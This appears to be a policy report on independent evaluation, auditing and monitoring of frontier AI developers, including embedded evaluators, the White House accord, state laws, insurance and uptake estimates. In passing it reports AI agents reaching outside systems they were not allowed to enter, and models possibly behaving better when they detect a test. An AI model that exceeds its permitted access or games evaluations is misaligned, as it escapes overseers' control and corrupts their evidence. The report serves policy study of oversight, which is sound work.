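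Most frameworks evaluate models in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025). The developer's own staff first test whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether the safeguards against it are good enough. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, for example, the second stage would test whether filters reliably block such requests. The developer also needs monitoring to notice if users later find a way around the filters.

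A company that writes its own framework can also weaken it, which a hospital can't do to its accreditor's rules. Anthropic's policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is defensible, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But the original pledge was meant to bind Anthropic in exactly that situation, when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

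### Guidance for outside evaluators

Developers, governments and evaluators have all published guidance on outside evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes how member companies use third-party assessments to confirm their own tests or add expertise they lack. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when it needs one. The American anaesthetists' 1986 standards, by contrast, set a minimum level of monitoring for every operation.

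The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES has broader official backing. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. NAAIMES wrote the guide partly for the third-party evaluators that businesses and governments rely on.

UK Government BEIS's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* is narrower but easier to enforce. Anyone submitting an evaluation under it must include a log showing that a person or an advanced model has completed at least one of the tasks. Suppose a test requires a model to break into a practice server, but a setup mistake makes the server unreachable. Every model will fail, and a developer could wrongly conclude that none of them can hack. A single successful attempt would show that the task is possible. Reviewers can check for this log much more easily than they can check whether an evaluation is "rigorous".

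Evaluators have tried to set terms of their own. In an open letter published on 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations set out conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

- The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
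- Each developer should use several evaluators with different expertise, and encourage them to report where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings and what access they had.

The signatures show support among people who want more outside evaluation, but they don't show how many developers meet the conditions.

Twelve days later Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one. For example, an evaluator with the right records can test a claim that no model has tried to switch off its monitoring software in the past six months, whereas a claim that the company takes safety seriously is too vague to test.

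An audit that only checks a developer's claims is incomplete, because the developer may make only claims it knows it can support. AVERI, a non-profit co-founded by Brundage (*The Launch of AVERI*), therefore defines auditing as both verifying a developer's claims and judging its practices against relevant standards. An auditor with good access to the company can verify its claims, but can judge its practices only once someone has written the standards.

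### The September pledges and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at leading developers reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator has roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. This access is a big advantage when a model might behave better because it recognises a test. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can run more tests, but an embedded one can also examine how the model behaved while engineers used it for ordinary work.

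Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the evaluators' condition on independence depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

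On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack or enter other systems;
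- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord gives more attention to monitoring than the 2023 commitments did. The outside auditor's main task is to check whether the company's monitoring works, which a safety test of a finished model would not show. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices themselves, much as chemical manufacturers did under Responsible Care.

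### What developers had done by early December

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge about a month after making it, by giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. It announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what METR could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

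Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs approval to publish. A reader who learns only that Anthropic "uses independent evaluators" can't tell which terms apply to a particular finding.

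OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't get employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator the internal material it needs for its assessment. A narrow scope can make an investigation more thorough, but it also makes the evaluator less likely to come across a problem nobody thought to ask about.

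The table compares the best-documented arrangement at each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only what the assessment needs |
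| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

In addition, Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the company had switched off a monitoring tool for a week, Apollo would have to find evidence of this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

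Both developers have chosen their own evaluators, which American nuclear operators do not do. This gives the evaluators the same reason to be lenient that ISO auditors have. But METR and Apollo also depend on their reputation for independence, which gives them a reason to be strict. Their right to complain publicly about redactions should also help.

The new arrangements cover monitoring as well as testing. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that no model tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, partly to help monitor training runs. These assessments could show whether a developer would notice a misbehaving agent, but they don't yet show that either developer's monitoring has improved.

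The other signatories of the accord had more time. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials met all six companies on 3 December and set dates for the main steps. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies were also to announce, by the end of December, a process for monitoring their models and keeping the models out of systems they should not enter. The dates make the accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor by the end of the year or doesn't. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and giving it little access.

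### State laws and whose criteria auditors apply

State laws could create steadier demand for audits than a voluntary accord. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder describes as transparency bills. Lawfare notes that the California and New York measures apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute that this exemption for smaller companies spares them extra work.

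An auditor needs criteria as well as access. These could come from the developer's own framework, a government agency or an outside standards body. If auditors check each developer against its own framework, developers have a reason to make their promises vague. Suppose one developer promises to test its models for hacking ability every two months, while another promises to do so "regularly". Over a year, the first runs five of its six promised tests and the second runs one. An auditor would fault only the first, even though it tested five times as often.

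The four main state measures on auditing and safety disclosure differ in where those criteria would come from:

- Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits from 2028. Without an agreed standard for advanced models, auditors would probably have to rely heavily on each developer's own framework.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is mainly about disclosure. An outsider who wanted to check a company under it would mostly compare the company's conduct with its own published safety plan.
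- California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Each organisation would have applied its own plan, with the attorney general's approval.
- California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, dealt with the auditors themselves. They would have had to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, while the criteria would have come from whichever law required the audit.

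SB 813 would have allowed several certifying organisations to compete. This might have encouraged them to develop better tests, but developers could also have looked for the most lenient certifier, a familiar problem with ISO certificates. AB 1405 addressed a different weakness, which is that a fully independent auditor can still not know how to test an advanced model.

These laws give standards bodies an opportunity to set audit criteria, especially if Illinois's auditors need common ones by 2028. If standards bodies are late, auditors with nothing else to use might well start from developers' own rules. The signatories of the White House accord are due to have minimum internal standards about a year before the Illinois audits begin.

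Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for more than these laws require. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. He compares this to aircraft inspection, but AI evaluators still mostly lack the detailed technical requirements that aircraft inspectors apply.

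### Why developers acted when they did

The incidents probably explain the timing of the September pledges better than published guidance does. The Frontier Model Forum had described third-party assessment a year earlier, and the developers had signed commitments on outside testing before that, but they embedded evaluators only after agents had reached outside systems. The accord's wording also reflects the incidents, as its first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

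Most of the specific guidance on embedded evaluation came too late to have prompted the pledges. The evaluators' open letter appeared six days after them, and Apollo's principles 18 days after. Guidance may instead have affected the terms. METR published its proposals, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions, the day before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. The final terms gave METR more freedom to publish than Anthropic had first wanted. But Reuters had also just reported on the dispute, so bad publicity may have had as much effect as METR's arguments.

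The example set by peers helps explain how quickly the idea spread. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge the same day, and the open letter cites posts by the heads of five companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as calls for embedded evaluation. A company that stayed silent after its rivals spoke might have looked careless. Technology companies have followed one another in this way before. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, recalls that Twitter's marks for verified accounts later appeared on Facebook and Instagram, and that governments sometimes turned such voluntary practices into law.

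Companies can copy the name of a practice more easily than its substance. Gupta gives the example of model cards, short documents that describe how a company trained and tested a model. Many developers publish them, but each decides what to include, and Meta disclosed its training data for one model but not for its successor. "Embedded evaluator" could become a similarly loose term, because evaluators' access already varies a lot between companies and even between evaluators at Anthropic.

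The influence of expected laws is the hardest to judge. Gupta thinks companies regulate themselves partly to avoid government measures they would like less, and the accord mentions that its steps might later become law. A signatory therefore had a reason to help write rules it could accept. This motive fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei is asking for compulsory testing, but a company that expects such testing also benefits from practising early and influencing how it works.

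The EU was also already putting pressure on developers. Its code of practice calls for outside testing, and fines became possible a month before the pledges. The code does not require evaluators to work inside a company as employees do, so it can't fully explain what Anthropic and OpenAI promised. But EU pressure would probably have led to some of the rise in outside testing even without the summer's incidents.

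## Whether AI standards bodies can expect similar uptake

If a standards body recommends that frontier developers evaluate and monitor their models, most will probably publish a policy promising to do so. They are likely to do much less monitoring than they promise unless someone with power over them checks the results. These predictions rest partly on older cases that differ from AI in important ways and partly on AI cases that are only a few years old.

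### The eight cases compared

| Case | Issuing body | Evidence that the practice works | Cost to adopters | Ease of checking | Penalty for ignoring it | Measured uptake | Practice in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia monitors | American Society of Anesthesiologists | Weak | High for oximeters in 1986, moderate for paralysis monitors | Easy | Possible lawsuit | Oximeter and capnograph: 6% of claims in 1985, 70% in 1989. Paralysis monitor: 49% of respondents had ever used one | Oximeters: near-universal. Paralysis monitors: 33% said they confirmed recovery |
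| Clinical guidelines | Medical societies and expert panels | Often strong | Usually low | Fairly easy if records show it | Usually none | 78% of doctors adopted the hepatitis B recommendation | 30% adhered to it; over 90% for beta-blockers after public measurement |
| Surgical checklist | World Health Organization | Mixed | Low | Form easy, conversation hard | Public reporting or mandates in some places | At least 98% of operations, as reported in Ontario | In one US evaluation, teams covered 80% of items in about half of operations |
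| Industrial codes and certificates | Trade bodies and ISO | Mixed | Moderate to high | Hard without an inspector | From none to lost customers or a plant shutdown | All members of the chemical association, all US nuclear utilities, 1.6 million ISO 9001 certificates | Chemical members' emissions fell no faster; about 20% fewer injuries after safety certification |
| Medical AI | Joint Commission, CHAI and research groups | Little | High for small hospitals | Hard | None yet | 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored some of it, before the guidance | Self-reports only |
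| General AI standards | NIST; ISO and IEC | Little | Moderate | Process easy, quality hard | Mostly none | Unknown | Sample audits for ISO/IEC 42001, none for NIST |
| European AI standards and code | CEN and CENELEC; experts appointed by the Commission | Too early to tell | High | Hard for the public | Company must prove compliance another way | No figures for EN 18286; most leading Western developers signed the code | Reports are confidential |
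| Frontier developers' promises | Governments, developers and evaluators | Little | High in staff time | Hard without inside access | Bad publicity | 16 companies signed the White House commitments | Public evidence for 53% of what they promised |

People seem to do the part of a recommendation that others can check. Oximeters, beta-blockers, nuclear inspections and ISO 9001 certificates all spread widely, and in each case someone whose opinion mattered to the adopter could tell fairly easily whether the adopter had complied. For example, employers could compare health plans' beta-blocker scores, and car makers could refuse a supplier without a certificate. Ontario's hospitals were under similar pressure to use the surgical checklist, but the ministry could easily see only a percentage on a form.

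Strong evidence and low cost affect uptake less than one might expect. Many heart attack patients did not receive cheap, well-tested beta-blockers, while hospitals bought expensive oximeters with little trial evidence behind them.

Some cases don't fit the pattern. Danish anaesthetists routinely used unreliable paralysis monitors, apparently without anyone forcing them to. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code a year before the Commission could fine anyone, although they knew fines were coming.

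Eight selected cases can't establish what causes uptake. Researchers tend to write about recommendations that spread dramatically or failed visibly, so there is little evidence about the many that people forgot. Eight cases are also too few to test the possible explanations. Four factors (evidence, cost, ease of checking and penalties), each either high or low, can combine in 16 ways, and eight cases can cover at most half. These factors also tend to occur together, since it is easier to penalise people for ignoring a practice that is easy to check. The uptake figures also measure different things, from malpractice claims to signatures.

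### Why AI uptake could be higher

There are few frontier developers, so a standards body can talk to all of them, and it is obvious when one stays out. The nuclear industry is evidence that this helps, because every American utility with a reactor joined INPO. But the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments showed evidence of only about half of what they had promised. Having few companies makes it easier to sign them up, but getting them to comply may also require inspectors, which INPO had.

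Large customers could require their suppliers to comply with AI standards, as they did with ISO 9001. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, quote someone at a multinational consulting firm that asked a small company to get certified. The process was intensive, but afterwards the company could also do business with many of the firm's competitors. Frontier developers are harder to pressure. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study from the University of Oxford, point out that general-purpose models have customers in every sector, so no single buyer has as much leverage over a developer as a supermarket chain has over its suppliers. A bank that wants monthly accuracy figures from OpenAI, for example, might not be able to insist on them.

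AI tests can also be automated. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, whereas someone has to watch a surgical team to find out whether its members talked to each other. Automation should make evaluation more common, but not necessarily better. The American anaesthesia registry's automated measure of paralysis monitoring, for example, doesn't show whether patients recovered. Groves and colleagues note that a different spelling or a synonym in a question can noticeably change a generative model's answer. A model that passes a fixed set of questions may therefore fail on slightly different ones.

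Finally, laws can refer to standards or spell out a test themselves. Ontario's reporting rule shows how quickly a legal duty can produce high reported compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can go wrong when the law names the measure. It requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, the ratio is:

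27 ÷ 30 = 0.90

A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless, but it would score close to a perfect 1. For reasons like this, several people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the law was a poor test of a system's risks, while others saw it as a useful first step towards normal auditing.

### Why it could be lower

Companies adopt some standards without outside pressure because they need compatibility. A railway, for example, can't exchange trains with its neighbours if its track is a different gauge. Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI developers have little need for their models to fit together, so most AI standards protect other people from harm and benefit the adopter much less. Their interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from formal standard-setting. Responsible Care also gave companies a weak incentive, because a chemical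 company's neighbours gained more from lower emissions than the company did.

Competition makes this worse when safety work takes time, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause suggests. But it can also spread good practice, as when Altman matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators within a day. An older example, from Groves and colleagues, is Volvo, which designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and published crash-test evidence. Other manufacturers copied the belt, and governments later required it. Unlike a seat belt, though, a developer's weekly monitoring of its models is invisible to buyers.

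Methods of measurement are also unsettled. An auditor can count the yes-or-no answers of a program that shortlists job applicants, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's paragraph stereotypes women or disabled people. Countries disagree about the standard too. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following the American four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, would be illegal to deploy in the UK. Anaesthetists dealt with similar doubts about their instruments by encouraging the use of oximeters before requiring it. AI standards bodies could do the same, but only if the tests improve as oximeters did.

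AI developers control most of the evidence about their systems, whereas the law required chemical companies to report their emissions. Even an outside test can mislead if the product detects it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that made their emissions look lower under test conditions, and an AI model may also behave better when it detects an evaluation. METR's access at Anthropic is a partial solution, but few evaluators have similar access.

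Models also change faster than standards. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi, while a developer that releases a model every three months would release between 6 and 12. The delay matters most for detailed tests. ISO 9001 has stayed in use for decades because it covers how a company manages its work, which changes slowly. For the same reason, some of the Oxford interviewees preferred certifying organisations to certifying models, because a model's certificate might be out of date almost immediately.

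### A field without a profession

People who test AI have no shared equivalent of the examinations, professional society and observant colleagues that anaesthetists have. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The interviewees broadly agreed that the field needs technical, legal and risk-management skills. They disagreed on what an "audit" is and on who should set standards and certify practitioners, and many suggested their own organisation for that role. The UK already has an estimated 500 or more companies offering AI assurance, about 80 of them specialists, and buyers have little basis for choosing among them.

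Certifying individual evaluators would help somewhat. BABL AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Privacy Professionals already run training or certification schemes. But experienced evaluators have little reason to take another exam, and if only newcomers do, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Skills also go out of date quickly. One interviewee said the methods for evaluating autonomous agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law. This seems sensible because someone who can audit a hiring tool for bias may know nothing about biological weapons.

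California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could exclude auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't by itself show which of the remaining auditors are competent.

The lack of a licensed profession for AI evaluation may matter less for frontier developers than for other organisations that use AI. Licensing did not get American anaesthetists to measure paralysis, while INPO, a single specialised inspectorate, covered the whole US nuclear power industry. A few expert teams could likewise inspect a dozen AI developers. They could not inspect thousands of hospitals, banks and employers, which would take far more competent auditors than exist.

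### General requirements or detailed tests

Roberts and Ziosi conclude from 50 interviews about standards for fairness in language models that bodies such as ISO are better suited to general requirements on process and management, and to "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is well established. They argue that these bodies should not try to write detailed tests for the newest models, and that faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, should write the technical specifications. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for bias before each release, and MLCommons might publish the test and update it every few months.

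Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. New organisations could replace ISO, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards, but internet companies needed common standards for their products to work. ISO could also use its fast-track procedures more. They think these would still be slower than a consortium, and would make it easier for companies to get weak rules through without scrutiny. Participation is already unequal. One interviewee contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

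The opposing view is that general standards are too vague to be worth auditing against. An interviewee who works on AI assurance certification told Groves and colleagues that it is "really difficult to assure something [against] a generic standard". Another said of some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, "I could comply by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Groves and colleagues want standards bodies to write standards for particular types of system and industry as well as broad ones.

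The Oxford proposal could work if the general standard required companies to use the current version of a named outside test, because an auditor could then check the result. If the standard required only "suitable" tests, companies could pick easy ones. Roberts and Ziosi found that ties between the formal standards bodies and the safety institutes appeared weak, so the vaguer requirement is more likely for now.

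Neither study measured uptake. Roberts and Ziosi report that adoption of international AI standards is low, but they base this on interviews because there is no public data on who uses which standard. They also say their case study is not meant to represent all of advanced AI.

### Whether insurers reward evaluation

Most insurers don't yet reward AI evaluation, and many are trying to avoid AI altogether. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to test, because good results wouldn't restore its coverage. A policy that doesn't mention AI gives the company no reason either,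 because the insurer hasn't priced the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced in this way.

A small specialist insurance market rewards evaluation. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy or error rate with its customer and pays out if the system performs worse. Underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before they offer cover. Fortune (2025) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to combine insurance, audits and certificates for AI agents. Its certificate requires technical retesting at least every quarter, and safer systems get better insurance terms, according to Why You Should Join, a promotional profile. If that is accurate, the better terms are one of the few direct financial rewards for repeated testing.

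These insurers have little influence over frontier developers. Their policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, whereas Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. They are likely to have more influence over smaller companies that need proof of insurance to win contracts.

It is also unclear whether insurers can judge AI systems. An error rate depends on the test questions, the evaluator and the model version, and Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports no known public demonstration that such scores predict claims. The article also objects, correctly, that an insurer isn't independent when it evaluates its own customers. But an insurer that passes an unsafe system may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a better reason to be strict than an ordinary ISO auditor has.

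Better data would help, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the Closed Claims Project, the anaesthetists' collection of malpractice claims, as a precedent. However, AIUC produced this report and sells AI insurance, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* shows, so it has an interest in the market's growth. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. CSIS describes research by Schwarcz and Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure.

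### Whether courts require it

No American court appears to have made AI evaluation a general legal duty. There is no single federal standard of care for AI, so courts will probably build one from industry practice, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. That would give AI standards some of the influence that the 1986 monitoring standards had over anaesthetists who feared lawsuits.

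Much depends on whether a chatbot counts as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that a court treated Character Technologies' chatbot as one and let product liability claims against the company proceed. If a chatbot is a product, plaintiffs can argue that its design was defective, and a company that never tested for the defect would have a weak defense. OpenAI told a Florida court in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot caused the harm and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes.

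Courts could soon test these questions. A San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users.

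California has given AI developers a mild legal incentive to have their systems audited. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, changed considerably from its 2025 form. A state agency, not the attorney general, will now designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and it has until January 2028 to set the rules. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any company to have an audit or make it liable solely for failing to meet a standard. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore cite an audit in its defence, though it may not help.

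### Estimate 1: publishing a policy

A standards body might recommend that every frontier developer publish a policy on how it evaluates and monitors its models. One estimate of the share that will have done so after two years is the share that agrees to the recommendation multiplied by the share of those that follow through.

Of the 11 large developers whose decisions on the EU's code are known, eight (73%) accepted its safety chapter and three (Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek) did not. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises the acceptance rate to 89%. For follow-through, the low figure is 64%, the average score for public reporting under the White House commitments, and the high figure is 98%, the checklist compliance that Ontario's hospitals reported once they had to publish it. The midpoint is 81% for both acceptance and follow-through.

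- Low: 0.73 × 0.64 ≈ 47%
- Middle: 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 66%
- High: 0.89 × 0.98 ≈ 87%

The estimate depends more on follow-through than on agreement. With the other factor held at its middle value, varying follow-through moves the estimate from 52% to 79%, while varying agreement moves it from 59% to 72%. The true figure is probably in the upper half of the range, because many leading developers already publish safety frameworks and could adapt them.

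### Estimate 2: continuous monitoring in substance

It is harder to estimate how much of the recommended monitoring these developers would carry out. That calculation starts from the first estimate and adds two steps.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Case that supplies the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a policy | 47% | 66% | 87% | Estimate 1 |
| It sets up monitoring of its models | 58% | 69% | 79% | US hospitals in 2024: low for monitoring most or all predictive models, high for monitoring any |
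| Staff monitor as recommended | 29% | 50% | 93% | Paralysis monitoring: Albany before and after its software prompt, and Weigel's hospital practice after its campaign |
| Share of recommended monitoring done | 8% | 23% | 64% | Product of the three steps |

The extremes are unlikely because every step would have to go badly, or every step would have to go well. The last step changes the estimate most, from 13% to 42% when the other steps stay at their middle values. Publishing a policy changes it from 16% to 30%, and setting up monitoring changes it from 19% to 26%.

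The result could be too low because the calculation assumes that developers without a published policy do no monitoring, and because software can do more of the work for an AI company than for an anaesthetist. It could be too high because the hospital figures are self-reported and may include very light monitoring. The figures for the last step come from only two hospitals, so they show how widely adherence can vary but not what is typical.

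If a standards body persuaded every developer to publish a policy but changed nothing else, the middle estimate would rise from 23% to about 35%. If it instead got developers to carry out their monitoring as reliably as Weigel's practice did, the estimate would rise to 42%, even with a third of developers publishing no policy.
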